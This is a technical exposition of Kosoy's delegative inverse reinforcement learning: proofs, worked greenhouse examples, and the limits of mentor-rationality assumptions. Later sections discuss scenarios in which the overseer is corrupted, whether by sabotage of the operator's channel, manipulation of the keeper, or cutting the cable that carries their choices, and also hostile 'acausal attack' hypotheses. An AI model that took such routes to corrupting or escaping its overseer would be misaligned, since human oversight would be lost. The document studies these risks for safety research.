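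The mentor favours action 2 by only about 1.6 percentage points, so the agent needs a large sample. After 36,000 delegations, the mentor has chosen action 2 about 570 more times than action 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 190, so the chance that the wrong action is ahead is roughly 1 in 700. The mentor's idle rounds during this period lose a little under 2% of the attainable value, and the agent then receives a reward of 1 in nearly every round. Its overall value is about 0.98, almost twice the mentor's.

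Longer horizons improve this result. With t = 100,000,000 and β = t^(3/4), the same degree of certainty takes 360,000 delegations, or 0.36% of the horizon instead of 3.6%. An agent that also becomes more certain as t grows can therefore bring its value as close to 1 as desired.

For this example, β only has to grow faster than the square root of t, because the agent faces the same choice in every round and can count the answers. The theorem's higher requirement covers arbitrary environments. Kosoy points out that the agent can do all its delegating at the start only because the example has a single situation outside the trap. In a richer environment, it may have to delegate again whenever it reaches a situation where the hypotheses disagree about what to do.

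### Everitt's objection

Tom Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, objected that the agent's regret should be linear. He reasoned that a soft maximiser, such as a Boltzmann mentor, has a positive probability of taking any action with a finite loss, and that traps have a finite loss.

Kosoy replied that the probability of a fatal mistake goes to zero as the horizon grows, and under her condition it falls very quickly. Suppose the mentor made every move for t rounds, and each fatal mistake lost t rounds of reward. The expected loss would be at most t × t × exp(-β) rounds of reward for each fatal action. With t = 1,000 and β = t^(3/4), or about 178, that is less than 10^-70 of a round. Nearly all the reward the mentor loses comes from ordinary mistakes such as idling.

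Everitt also asked what would stop the agent from delegating every time. If there were always some chance that an action had infinitely negative value, delegating would always be worthwhile. Kosoy answered that losses can't be infinite in this setting, because discounting and bounded rewards keep every value between 0 and 1. An action with a one-in-a-billion chance of being fatal, and no other drawback, has an expected loss of at most one billionth. The agent can accept that risk if the alternative is to let the mentor idle half the time. The designer also doesn't have to label dangerous situations in advance, because the theorem doesn't require such labels in the list of hypotheses.

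Because the agent accepts such risks, its safety guarantee is much weaker than the mentor's. In a later discussion, Kosoy put the mentor's chance of an unsafe action in any one round at most at roughly exp(-β), and the agent's chance over a whole horizon at most at roughly t^(2/3)/β. With t = 1,000,000 and β ≈ 31,600, the agent's limit is about 0.3. If β keeps growing as t^(3/4), the limit falls to 1% only when t reaches 10^24. These are only upper limits, and the true risk may be far lower, as it is in the three-action example.

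### Could a person meet the condition?

Kosoy's original post calls its assumption about the mentor unrealistically strong. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), published later that year, calls the assumption rather strong and singles out the requirement that the mentor's most likely action be optimal.

That requirement rules out any systematic error, however small. Suppose a keeper gives the plants slightly too much water 60% of the time and exactly the right amount 40% of the time. If overwatering loses even a billionth of the attainable value, the keeper violates the condition for every positive β. Yet a mentor may waste nearly half of all rounds through random error, as in the three-action example, as long as the best action remains slightly more likely. Experts surely have some habits that are slightly worse than the best alternative, and the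 condition does not allow for them.

A mentor who plans for the wrong horizon will also make systematic errors. For example, a fertiliser might double the reward from 0.5 to 1 for a thousand rounds and then ruin the soil for good. A keeper who plans with t = 100 will use it, since the damage is too far ahead to outweigh the gain. At t = 1,000,000, using it loses almost all the attainable value. Skalse and Abate found a similar sensitivity in ordinary IRL, where none of the standard models of the demonstrator guarantees the right optimal policies if the learner assumes the wrong discount rate.

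A person can also press the wrong button by accident, whatever the consequences. If a fatal action with a loss of 1 happens one ten-thousandth as often as the right action, β can be at most ln(10,000), or about 9.2, which t^(2/3) exceeds at a horizon of 28 rounds. Reducing the slips to one in a billion raises the limit on β to 20.7, which t^(2/3) exceeds at 95 rounds. These horizons aren't exact cut-offs, since the theorem only concerns growth, but a person with a fixed rate of fatal slips will fail the condition as t increases.

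A safety catch would make the greenhouse much safer, but it wouldn't make the mentor β-rational either. Suppose releasing the weedkiller takes two separate key turns, so an accident requires two slips in a row. The rationality condition applies at every history, including those where the mentor has already turned the first key. The second turn is then fatal, and the mentor's chance of making it must still be below exp(-β).

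Mistakes that are far from fatal must also be extremely rare. If each round lasts a second, a million rounds take about eleven and a half days, and a mistake that wastes a thousand rounds loses about 17 minutes. With β = t^(3/4), the mentor may make such a mistake at most 2 × 10^-14 times as often as they take the best action, and hardly anyone is that reliable for eleven days.

Avoiding traps doesn't require such extreme care. If the agent delegates 10,000 times in a million rounds, a mentor who makes a fatal mistake once in ten million delegations creates a total risk of 0.1%. A careful person with good equipment could conceivably be that reliable. The condition is far stricter because β determines both the rate of fatal mistakes and how clearly the mentor prefers a useful action to a slightly worse one, and β has to be large for that preference to show. Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover a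 mentor whose everyday choices reveal the goal well enough but whose fatal mistakes are very rare rather than as rare as the condition requires.

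## How the agent learns from the mentor's moves, and why the proof works

Kosoy's two propositions reduce the problem to finding one policy that succeeds on every finite list of hypotheses. Lemma A, in the appendix of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provides this policy when the mentor is strictly β-rational. The agent delegates to the mentor when it can't tell which action is good, and otherwise acts on its own. Most of the proof is a count of how often the agent can be unsure.

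### The algorithm

Suppose there are N hypotheses and |A| actions, and the horizon t is greater than N³. The agent starts with a belief of 1/N in each hypothesis and repeats four steps in every round:

1. For each hypothesis, calculate the loss of every action at the present history. Average these losses over the hypotheses, weighted by belief, to get one expected loss per action.
2. If the smallest expected loss is below ε = 1/(β t^(1/3)), take that action. Otherwise delegate.
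3. Update the beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the observation and, after a delegation, the mentor's action.
4. Drop every hypothesis whose belief is now t^(-1/3) or less, and rescale the rest.

Because t is greater than N³, the starting belief 1/N is above the limit in step 4, so the agent doesn't discard any hypothesis at the start. If something happens that all the remaining hypotheses rule out, the agent goes back to equal beliefs. Kosoy calls this rule arbitrary, and the proof doesn't depend on it.

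The three-action environment illustrates the steps. Of its actions A, B and C, one is useful, one is idle and one is fatal. In this example, the observations are always the same, so only the mentor's choices provide evidence. We set t to 1,000,000 and assume the mentor is Boltzmann-rational with β = t. This mentor takes the useful action 73% of the time and the idle one 27% of the time, and practically never takes the fatal one. The agent drops a hypothesis when its probability falls to 1%. Wasting one round loses about 10^-6, and ε is 10^-8, so the agent acts only when it expects to lose less than a hundredth of a round.

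Suppose the mentor's first seven choices are A, A, B, A, A, A, A. The beliefs change as follows.

| Useful | Idle | Fatal | Start | After A | After A, A | After A, A, B | After four more As |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 17% | 37% | 44% | 73% | 99.3% |
| A | C | B | 17% | 37% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| B | A | C | 17% | 13% | 6% | 27% | 0.7% |
| C | A | B | 17% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| B | C | A | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
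| C | B | A | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The mentor's first choice of A eliminates both hypotheses in which A is fatal, and its one choice of B eliminates both in which B is fatal. The agent is then unsure only which of the two is the idle action. After six choices, it still gives a 1.8% chance that A is idle, so taking A would carry an expected loss of 1.8% of a round, and the agent delegates once more. The seventh choice lowers that chance to 0.7%, and the agent drops the rival hypothesis and takes A in every later round.

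In step 1, the agent calculates each loss as if it were about to learn the truth and act perfectly from then on. It never plans to gather information. It asks for help whenever no action looks good enough, and the proof has to show that asking always has some value.

### Adding up the losses

The proof starts from an identity. The agent's total shortfall from the best attainable value is the sum, over all rounds n, of

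exp(-n/t) × (expected loss of the action taken in round n).

The identity assigns the whole loss from a mistake to the round in which the agent or mentor makes it. In the greenhouse, the round in which someone releases weedkiller has a loss of 1. Every later round has a loss of 0, because all actions in a poisoned greenhouse have the same value. To derive the identity, Kosoy writes the best value at the start as a telescoping sum of differences between V in one round and discounted V in the next, then subtracts the rewards the agent gets.

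The weights exp(-n/t) add up to at most 1 + t, so the total weighted loss can stay small if the agent loses a little in every round or more in a few. When the agent acts for itself, its expected loss is below ε. When it delegates, the mentor's rationality limits the expected loss to at most |A|/(eβ). With three actions, t = 1,000,000 and β = t, these bounds are 10^-8 and 1.1 × 10^-6. The loss in a delegated round may therefore be about 110 times the loss in an ordinary one, and the agent has to delegate in only a small share of the rounds.

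The expected loss in step 1 is the agent's own estimate. It may be badly wrong under any single hypothesis, but it is right on average if the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the list. The proof therefore first bounds the average shortfall over all N hypotheses and considers individual hypotheses at the end.

### Why the mentor's choice must be informative

Whenever the agent delegates, its remaining hypotheses give different probabilities for the mentor's actions, so the mentor's choice will support some hypotheses more than others. If they all gave the same probabilities, the mentor's most likely action would be the same under every hypothesis. A β-rational mentor's most likely action is optimal, so that action would have a loss of 0 under every hypothesis, and the agent would have taken it without delegating.

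Kosoy's Proposition A.3 puts a number on this. It measures information in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms: learning the result of a fair coin toss gives ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and learning which of N equally likely hypotheses is true gives ln N. If every action has an expected loss of at least ε, and the agent believes each remaining hypothesis with probability at least βε, the expected information in the mentor's choice is at least

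(1 - 1/e)² β² ε² / (8|A|²) nats.

The argument has four steps:

1. For each hypothesis, divide the probability of every mentor action by the probability of the most likely one. The favourite gets a score of 1, and the rationality condition limits any other action's score to exp(-β × loss).
2. Average each action's score over the hypotheses. Since every action has an expected loss of at least ε, the average score of every action is at most 1 - (1 - 1/e)βε. This uses the convexity of the exponential, together with the condition that no hypothesis has a belief below βε.
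3. If the hypotheses agreed on the mentor's behaviour, their shared favourite would have an average score of exactly 1. The gap of (1 - 1/e)βε is therefore a measure of disagreement. Translated back into ordinary probabilities, it means that the hypotheses' predictions differ from their common average by at least the gap divided by 2|A|. (The difference here is the sum of absolute differences over all actions, averaged over the hypotheses.)
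4. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts a difference in probabilities into information. The information is at least half the square of the difference, which gives the formula.

The agent's threshold is ε = 1/(β t^(1/3)), so βε = t^(-1/3), which doesn't depend on β. Each delegation therefore gives at least (1 - 1/e)²/(8|A|²) × t^(-2/3) nats of information, however rational the mentor is. A higher β reduces the reward lost in delegated rounds and makes the agent stricter about its own actions, but it doesn't lower the proof's bound on the number of delegations.

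The agent starts with ln N nats of uncertainty. A surprising observation can raise its uncertainty for a while, but on average evidence never does, and uncertainty can't fall below zero. Dividing ln N by the minimum gain per delegation gives a limit on the expected number of delegations:

8|A|² ln N / (1 - 1/e)² × t^(2/3).

This holds for the entire infinite run, not only the first t rounds, because every delegation, however late, counts against the same ln N.

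Kosoy's 2019 paper on delegative reinforcement learning uses the same kind of budget and compares it with Russo and Van Roy's analysis of Thompson sampling, a method that acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs. Each delegation yields more information in the 2019 setting because the mentor never takes a fatal action, so one observed choice can refute a hypothesis. The guaranteed gain there shrinks in proportion to the belief threshold. In Lemma A it shrinks with the square of the threshold, because a β-rational mentor may prefer the better of two actions only slightly. Similarly, detecting a coin's bias takes four times as many tosses when the bias is half as large.

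### Dropping hypotheses

Proposition A.3 requires every remaining belief to be at least βε, so the agent drops unlikely hypotheses. Suppose the agent in the three-action example kept a hypothesis with a belief of one in a million, under which the action that all the others recommend is fatal. The expected loss of that action would be 10^-6, a hundred times ε, so the agent would delegate. The mentor would probably take the action and refute the hypothesis. But the agent was already almost certain of this outcome, so it would gain only about a millionth of a nat, and a budget of ln 6 = 1.79 nats would allow more than a million such delegations. As Kosoy explains in the 2019 paper, an agent that drops unlikely hypotheses can take calculated risks.

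However, setting a belief to zero breaks Bayes' rule, and the entropy argument applies only to beliefs that follow it. Kosoy gets around this by comparing the real run with an imaginary one. In the imaginary run, the agent learns which hypothesis is true whenever the true one becomes unlikely enough to drop. If the agent receives no such information, every hypothesis below the limit must be false, so Bayes' rule requires the agent to set its belief in each of them to zero. The entropy argument therefore holds in the imaginary run.

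The real and imaginary runs are the same unless the agent drops the true hypothesis. The agent can drop at most N - 1 hypotheses, since at least one must remain, and each one it drops has a probability of at most t^(-1/3) of being true. The chance that the runs differ is therefore at most (N - 1)/t^(1/3). Values lie between 0 and 1, so even if the agent loses all value after such an error, this adds at most (N - 1)/t^(1/3) to its average shortfall.

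An error of this kind can lose the agent all its reward. In the three-action example, the mentor might by chance take the idle action often enough for the agent to mistake it for the useful one. The agent would then idle forever, because it would see nothing to contradict its belief and would never delegate again. At t = 1,000,000, the proof limits the chance of this to at most 5%, and direct calculation gives about 1%.

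### The loss bound and the exponent 2/3

Three costs make up the final bound on the average shortfall:

- The agent's own actions lose at most (1 + t)ε, which is (1 + t)/(β t^(1/3)).
- Delegated rounds lose at most |A|/(eβ) each, times the limit on their expected number.
- Dropping the truth by mistake costs at most (N - 1)/t^(1/3).

Added together, they give

average shortfall ≤ (1 + 1/t + 8|A|³ ln N / (e(1 - 1/e)²)) × t^(2/3)/β + (N - 1)/t^(1/3).

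The last term vanishes as t grows, for any mentor. The rest vanishes if β grows faster than t^(2/3), which the theorem assumes. As in the proof of Proposition 1, the shortfall under each hypothesis is at most N times the average, so it also goes to zero, which proves the lemma.

A reader's comment under *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains where the exponent comes from. Suppose the agent dropped hypotheses at a threshold of t^(-1/x) for some other number x, with ε = 1/(β t^(1/x)) to match. Its own actions would lose about t × ε in total. It would delegate about t^(2/x) times, because the information from each delegation falls with the square of the threshold, and each delegation would lose about 1/β. Up to constant factors, the two total losses are as follows.

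| Drop beliefs below | Loss from the agent's own actions | Loss from delegated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| t^(-1/2) | t^(1/2)/β | t/β |
| t^(-1/3) | t^(2/3)/β | t^(2/3)/β |
| t^(-1/4) | t^(3/4)/β | t^(1/2)/β |

Making the agent stricter reduces the loss from its own mistakes but increases the loss from asking the mentor. The larger of the two losses is smallest when 1 - 1/x = 2/x, which gives x = 3 and makes both losses of order t^(2/3)/β.

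The post doesn't prove that a less rational mentor would be insufficient, and in the three-action environment such a mentor is enough for an agent that delegates until it is nearly certain. Lemma A's agent doesn't wait that long. With t = 1,000,000 and β = t^(3/4), or about 31,600, ε is about a third of a round, so the agent acts as soon as it is 68% sure that an action is useful rather than idle. By direct calculation, it reaches that point after about 600 delegations and is wrong 31% of the time. It then learns nothing from its own actions, so it keeps making the same mistake.

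So with this mentor, the agent actually incurs the first of the three losses, and a tighter proof would not remove it. The exponent 2/3 is a property of this agent, which uses one rule for all environments. By Proposition 1, a Bayes-optimal agent would do well in the long-horizon limit wherever any agent does, including with the less rational mentors that suffice in the three-action case.

In October 2017, Kosoy restated the result in the usual form for online learning, as a regret of order n^(2/3) over n rounds. This rate holds only if the mentor is more rational than the theorem requires. Measured in rounds of lost reward, the main term of the regret bound is t^(5/3)/β, which is of order t^(2/3) if β is of order t or more. A mentor who chooses by softmax on the next reward meets this condition in an environment where actions have no lasting effects. With β = t^(3/4), the bound is of order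 t^(11/12), which grows only slightly more slowly than t.

### Six hypotheses in numbers

For the three-action environment, Kosoy's formulas with N = 6 and |A| = 3 give a delegation limit of about 323 × t^(2/3). This is below t only when t exceeds 3.4 × 10^7, so at shorter horizons the limit doesn't rule out delegating in all of the first t rounds. With β = t, the bound on the average shortfall is about 362/t^(1/3). This bound falls to 10% near t = 5 × 10^10, which at one action per second is about 1,500 years. The six hypotheses differ only in the labels of the actions, so the shortfall is the same under each, and the average shortfall equals the worst-case shortfall.

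The example is simple enough that we can calculate the expected number of delegations directly. The next table compares this number with the proof's limits for the same mentor.

| Horizon t | Limit on delegations | Delegations actually expected | Limit on average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 3.2 million | 10 | Above 1, so no limit at all |
| 10^9 | 323 million | 15 | 36% |
| 10^12 | 32 billion | 22 | 3.6% |

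The gap is enormous because the proof allows for the least informative delegations possible. At t = 10^6, it assumes only 5.5 × 10^-7 nats from each delegation. In this example, the mentor's first choice provides about 0.52 nats, more than a quarter of the total the agent needs. The limits would be closer to the actual values for hypotheses that the mentor's behaviour barely distinguishes.

The bounds are even weaker for less rational mentors. For β = t^(3/4), which meets the theorem's condition, the bound on the average shortfall doesn't fall to 10% until t is about 4 × 10^42. Lemma A proves that the shortfall goes to zero, but we can learn little from it about how a real agent would perform over a realistic length of time. A designer who wanted to know how fast the shortfall shrinks would have to analyse the particular list of hypotheses.

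### What the agent would have to compute

The proof treats V and Q as known for every hypothesis. When the environment may depend on the whole history, computing them can require searching through every possible future. With three actions and 100 rounds, there are 3^100 sequences of actions, or about 5 × 10^47, before allowing for different observations.

If the hypotheses are Markov decision processes with few states, standard planning methods find V and Q quickly. Each round then takes little computation, since the agent updates N beliefs and averages N × |A| losses. The agent solves one planning problem per hypothesis and, unlike a Bayes-optimal agent, doesn't have to plan over what it might learn. This makes it feasible in some cases where the Bayes-optimal policy isn't, but it relies on the crude stopping rule that failed so often in the example above.

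Long lists of hypotheses are harder to handle. An agent meant to learn about an unfamiliar world might consider every hypothesis that a short program can describe, and the number of programs doubles with each additional bit, reaching about a billion at 30 bits. The initial uncertainty is then only ln N = 20.8 nats, but the lemma requires t to be greater than N³, which is about 10^27. Even with a thousand hypotheses, limiting the average loss from dropping the true hypothesis to 1% takes a horizon of about 10^15.

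*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes her approach as "desiderata-first", meaning that she states a precise criterion for a good algorithm and then looks for algorithms that provably meet it. Lemma A is best read as showing that the criterion can be met. Neither the 2017 post nor Kosoy's 2019 paper reports an experiment. The 2019 paper includes pseudocode for its related algorithm, but there seems to be no published implementation of either. An implementation for a few small Markov decision processes would be easy enough to write, and it would show how far typical delegation counts lie below the proof's limits.

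### Dependence on the prior

Lemma A assumes a finite list of hypotheses with equal prior probabilities. The theorem also covers infinite lists and unequal priors, but it gives no rate of convergence. The time the agent takes to do well under the true hypothesis depends on that hypothesis's prior probability.

This matters most if the prior includes hostile hypotheses. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions the problem of "acausal attack", in which some hypotheses describe a world where a hostile party simulates the agent's surroundings to steer it. Suppose such a hypothesis matches the true one until a decisive round, then makes a harmful action look best. If the agent considers both plausible, it finds no action that is good under both, so it delegates. The mentor's choice then provides evidence against the hostile hypothesis before the agent has done any damage.

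Kosoy believes that DIRL is effective against such attacks "to some extent". The protection depends on the agent still considering the true hypothesis. At t = 1,000,000, an agent that gave more than 99% of its prior to hostile hypotheses would have discarded the true one immediately, and the hostile hypotheses would have agreed with it on everything until it was too late. Lemma A rules this out by assuming equal beliefs and t > N³, but it may be possible with an unequal prior. Kosoy left for future work how much harm an adversary could do by controlling a given share of the prior.

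### When the truth is not on the list

Every step of the proof assumes that one of the N hypotheses is exactly true (realizability). If this assumption fails, the agent's uncertainty still shrinks with each delegation, but the agent may be growing more certain of a false hypothesis.

Suppose a keeper waters the plants when the soil is dry and leaves them alone when it is wet, and the soil is wet 60% of the time. The agent has only two hypotheses, and neither involves the soil. In the first, the keeper likes watering and does it 73% of the time, and in the second, the keeper likes idling and does that 73% of the time. With t = 1,000,000, the agent drops one hypothesis after about 19 delegations on average, and about 88% of the time it keeps the idling one.

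The agent then idles in every round, and the soil dries out. The keeper would water now, but the agent has no doubts left, so it doesn't ask. Resetting the agent to equal beliefs after an impossible observation doesn't help either. Both hypotheses allow for a keeper who sometimes waters and sometimes doesn't, so nothing impossible has happened.

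## Mentors who are mistaken about the world or have been corrupted

So far the keeper has always known which tap carries water. Kosoy's theorem depends on this, because it measures an action's loss in the true environment, and a keeper who confuses the taps will favour an action with a large loss. Kosoy calls the assumption unrealistic, since any human operator is unsure about some things. She also argues that no guarantee can drop it completely, since nobody choosing between two unmarked buttons can do well in every world. At most, a designer can reasonably expect an agent that makes the best use of what the designer knows.

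### Optimal by the mentor's own beliefs

Corollary 1 of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this expectation into a theorem. The mentor now has beliefs as well as a goal, and the beliefs give each possible environment a probability. The agent knows neither the goal nor the beliefs. Its prior covers pairs, each made up of a type of mentor (a goal, a set of beliefs and a way of acting) and an environment. The corollary has two main conditions:

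- The mentor is β-rational relative to its own beliefs. Its V and Q are averages over the environments it considers possible, given everything that has happened so far.
- The agent's prior treats the mentor's beliefs as calibrated. If the agent knew that its mentor was 90% sure of something at the start, the agent would be 90% sure of it too.

Then, for every type of mentor, the agent's expected value approaches the best expected value any policy could achieve, when both are calculated using the probabilities in the mentor's initial beliefs.

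Suppose a keeper has an old plan of the pipes and is 90% sure that the left tap carries water and the right one weedkiller. A rain barrel is safe but supplies only enough water to earn 0.7 per round. Given the keeper's beliefs, the left tap is the best choice, worth about 0.9 per round. An agent that doesn't know what the plan shows can delegate, watch the keeper open the left tap, and then keep using it. If the plan is out of date, the plants die and the agent earns almost nothing, but the corollary still holds because it concerns the average over what the keeper thought possible.

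The agent also inherits the keeper's overconfidence. If plans like this one are right only 60% of the time, the left tap is worth 0.6 on average, and the barrel would have been the better choice. The agent can't discover this in advance because, under its prior, the keeper's 90% is accurate.

The proof combines all the environments the mentor considers possible into one. In this blended environment, the probability of the next observation is the one the mentor would assign after the history so far. The mentor's predictions change with new evidence, so the blended environment depends on the whole history, which Kosoy's theorem allows. The mentor isn't mistaken about the blended environment, so the original theorem applies to a list with one such environment for each type of mentor. Calibration ensures that the agent's own expectations, given a type of mentor, match the blended environment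 for that type.

This proof demands a lot of the mentor. The blended environment updates by Bayes' rule after every observation, so a β-rational mentor must do the same, and must also recognize when an action is worth trying for what it would teach. A keeper who opens the left tap, sees the leaves turn brown and still trusts the plan as much as before does not meet this condition. The corollary covers a mentor who lacks information, but not one who draws poor conclusions from the information it has.

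A mentor's mistake can also mislead the agent about the goal. Suppose the agent considers two types of keeper equally likely. One wants living plants and is 90% sure that the left tap carries water. The other wants bare ground and is 90% sure that the left tap carries weedkiller. Both would open the left tap. If the leaves then turn brown, the calibrated agent becomes 90% sure that the keeper wanted bare ground, even if the keeper was a plant lover who was wrong about the tap. If the plants can still recover, delegating again will probably reveal which type the keeper is, because only the plant lover has a reason to switch taps.

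Kosoy presents the corollary as a way to pass a designer's knowledge to an agent without writing it into an elaborate prior by hand. In a later discussion, she concedes that being optimal according to the mentor's beliefs is worse than being optimal in the true environment, but points out that building such an agent is still the best possible strategy from the mentor's perspective.

### When the agent converges to the truth

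Corollary 2 gives a stronger result when the environments the mentor considers possible form a list that is learnable for the mentor's goal without a mentor's help. The agent's shortfall then goes to zero in each of these environments. The mentor may think the true environment very unlikely, but must give it nonzero probability. By Corollary 1, the agent is nearly optimal on average over the mentor's beliefs, and the averaging argument behind Proposition 1 extends this to each environment.

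For example, suppose the wrong tap is just dry. The keeper is still 90% sure of the left tap, which is the wrong one. The agent opens it, gets no water, and switches to the right tap in the next round. At t = 1,000, the keeper's mistaken belief loses the agent 0.001 of the attainable value, whereas it lost almost everything when the wrong tap carried weedkiller.

A mentor who strongly disbelieves the truth can delay this for a long time. Suppose the greenhouse earns 0.5 per round, and the keeper sees one chance in a million that a new feed would raise that to 1. A trial does no lasting harm but takes ten rounds that earn nothing, so it gives up 5 units of reward for an expected gain of about t/2,000,000 units. By the keeper's beliefs, the trial is worthwhile only if t is above ten million. With t = 1,000,000, the agent never tries the feed, and if the feed does work, the agent earns only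 about half of what it could have. If the keeper considers the feed impossible, Corollary 2 gives no guarantee at any horizon.

### Acting as if corruption were the worst outcome

A mistaken mentor still pursues the right goal, but in a corrupt state the mentor's actions no longer reflect the true reward. Kosoy lists three ways this could happen with a human operator. Something could sabotage the channel that carries the operator's data to the machine (she calls this "wireheading"), manipulate the operator, or replace the operator with someone or something else. The agent can't be expected to recognise such a state once it is in one, because the evidence it would normally rely on has been corrupted.

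Kosoy's definition of July 2017 treats corruption as an event that can't be undone once it has happened. It has to be avoidable at little cost, which means that some family of policies meets two conditions as t grows:

- Its shortfall from the best attainable value goes to zero.
- Its chance of causing the event within D(t) rounds also goes to zero, for some D(t) that grows faster than t.

The mentor must act as if everything after corruption will go as badly as possible. Kosoy replaces the true reward with an altered one, which is the same until corruption and afterwards gives only the lowest value that any policy could obtain from that point. While uncorrupted, the mentor must be strictly β-rational for the altered reward, but once corrupted it can do anything.

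The proof then applies Lemma A, which provides an agent that does nearly as well as possible under the altered reward. The altered reward never overstates the value of a policy, and because corruption is avoidable, the best altered value approaches the best true value as t grows. The agent therefore also does nearly as well as possible under the true reward. The mentor's actions after corruption don't matter, because by then no action can change the altered reward.

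Kosoy says that the required aversion to corruption "seems much too strong". Suppose one action cuts the cable that carries the keeper's choices. If the agent already knows which tap to open, cutting the cable might waste only one round. Over a long horizon, strict β-rationality lets a keeper waste one round almost as often as they take the best action. But under this definition the keeper has to assume that a cut cable leads to weedkiller, so they must practically never cut it. Kosoy points out that an agent can usually do better than the worst possible policy by using its prior alone. She left partial corruption and corruption caused by unobservable random events for future work.

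### The brick on round 2

A reader of the post argued that almost any event meets the definition of avoidable if it does no lasting damage. Suppose a brick is certain to hit the agent in the face on round 2 because the agent could dodge but stands still. One blow removes a vanishing share of the total reward, which satisfies the first condition. For the second, the reader assumed that D(t) could be any function that grows more slowly than t, and chose D(t) = 1. The agent avoids the brick for one round, so the blow counts as avoidable even though it is certain to land.

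The objection misreads the post, which requires D(t) to grow faster than t. At a horizon of a thousand rounds, a policy that avoids the brick for only one round doesn't qualify. A brick that the agent could dodge still correctly counts as avoidable, because some policy keeps dodging it.

The theorem would guarantee too much if it used the reader's weaker condition. Suppose the brick is certain to hit the mentor, who presses buttons at random from then on. The weaker condition would count this as avoidable corruption, so the theorem would guarantee nearly optimal value with a mentor who is useless after round 2. The proof would also fail, because it has to treat all reward after round D(t) as lost, and that reward carries a share exp(-D(t)/t) of the total weight. With t = 1,000, the share is 99.9% if D = 1 but only 0.005% if D = 10t.

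The reader concluded that the condition is meaningful only for lasting failures. This fairly describes Kosoy's guarantee as a whole, but it isn't a flaw in the definition. An agent that meets the guarantee can still be hit in the face by a hundred bricks, if it loses only a hundred rounds to them and the horizon is long.

### Reading the loss from the mentor's behaviour

On 30 November 2017, Kosoy replaced the definition. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* starts from what the mentor does and gives every action an implied loss, using the formula that limits the true loss under strict β-rationality:

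implied loss of a = ln(max α / α(a)) / β.

The action the mentor is most likely to take has an implied loss of 0, and an action the mentor never takes has an infinite one. Implied losses can be calculated for any mentor, sensible or not. A β-rational mentor must meet a new condition. Whatever policy the agent follows, the expected sum of exp(-n/t) × implied loss over all rounds n must be at least the expected sum of exp(-n/t) × true loss. A deficit is allowed if it vanishes as t grows.

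A strictly β-rational mentor meets this condition in every round. The new version applies it only to the totals, so some mentors with systematic errors also qualify. A keeper who always does the wrong thing in the first hundred rounds, losing up to one round's reward each time, leaves a deficit of at most 100/t. This approaches zero as t grows, so the keeper qualifies if they are rational afterwards.

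The only change to the algorithm is that the agent averages the implied losses over its remaining hypotheses, instead of the true losses V minus Q. It therefore doesn't use the reward or solve a planning problem for each hypothesis, and needs only each hypothesis's account of the environment and of the mentor's behaviour. The reward matters only for whether that behaviour is good enough. The rest of Lemma A's proof is unchanged, and the lemma's bound on the shortfall gains one term, which vanishes as t grows.

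### States the mentor would never enter

Suppose a corrupt state can be reached only through an action the mentor never takes, such as cutting the cable. Any run that includes this action already has an infinite implied loss, which is at least as large as any true losses that follow. The mentor can therefore behave arbitrarily in the corrupt state, even recommending weedkiller in every round.

The agent stays out for the same reason. If cutting the cable has an infinite implied loss under even one of the remaining hypotheses, its average loss is infinite too, so the agent won't do it. An uncorrupted mentor won't cut it either when the agent delegates. The protection depends on the agent keeping the right hypothesis, because the average loss is no longer infinite if the agent drops the only one in which the keeper would never cut the cable.

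The implied loss for the action that leads to corruption only has to be 1, not infinite, because a run can't lose more than all its attainable value. The mentor may then take this action at most exp(-β) times as often as its favourite, which is the same limit as for a trap that destroys everything.

The revision also covers partial corruption. Suppose the mentor's implied losses in a corrupt state may be too small by up to δ per round, so that the mentor might favour an action that is worse than the best one by δ. Kosoy's sufficient condition is that the run has built up enough surplus before it enters that state. (The surplus is the total implied loss minus the total true loss, though a slip in the printed formula subtracts Q where it should be added.) For a state entered near the start, the surplus must be at least

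δ / (1 - exp(-1/t)),

or about δ × t. This is the most that the misjudgements could cost over the rest of the run.

The next table shows what this means for t = 1,000,000 and β ≈ 31,600, if a single action leads into the corrupt state and does no other harm.

| Possible misjudgement in each corrupt round | Most it can cost in total | Highest probability of the corrupting action, relative to the favourite |
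|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 of a round's reward | 100 rounds | 4% |
| 0.01 of a round's reward | 10,000 rounds | Less than 10^-137 |
| A whole round's reward | All future reward | Less than 10^-13,733 |

The mentor thus needs far less caution about mild corruption than about total corruption, a difference the July definition couldn't express. The mentor can also spread its caution over several steps. If it takes ten conversations to talk the keeper into the error in the middle row, each conversation needs only a tenth of the surplus, and the keeper may start each one up to 2 × 10^-14 times as often as they take the best action.

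For δ above 1/t, Kosoy's condition is stricter than necessary, because it requires a surplus above 1 to cover a loss that can't exceed 1.

Corruption that nobody causes is harder to cover. Suppose there is a 1% chance within the horizon that the keeper leaves, in full view of the camera, and a stranger who wants bare ground takes over the controls. The keeper did nothing earlier to warn against this, so there is no surplus to offset the deficit, which can be as large as 1%. Unless this chance goes to zero as the horizon grows, the agent's shortfall may not go to zero either.

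### The reactor and the diary

Both definitions assume a mentor who judges well at every uncorrupted history, including histories created by the agent's own plans. In a 2018 discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, a reader asked why anyone should expect such a mentor to exist, since judging which actions are catastrophic would require understanding much of how the AI makes its decisions, including its models of the world.

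Kosoy agreed that the problem was real. A person who acts sensibly alone may not do so when taking over someone else's work halfway through. Even if an AI has acted exactly as the mentor would have, the mentor can't see its reasons and so can't continue its work. In the greenhouse, an agent might spend three hundred rounds mixing chemicals in a tank and then delegate the decision to open the valve. To be β-rational, the keeper must almost certainly choose correctly, but a real keeper wouldn't know what was in the tank.

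Kosoy's solution was a shared written record, which she called a diary. The mentor writes down as much of its reasoning as it can, and the diary counts as part of the environment. The agent, which learns to act as the mentor would at its best, also writes in the diary. She suggested building the diary's rules into the agent's prior, perhaps with an assumption that writing in it has no side effects on the world.

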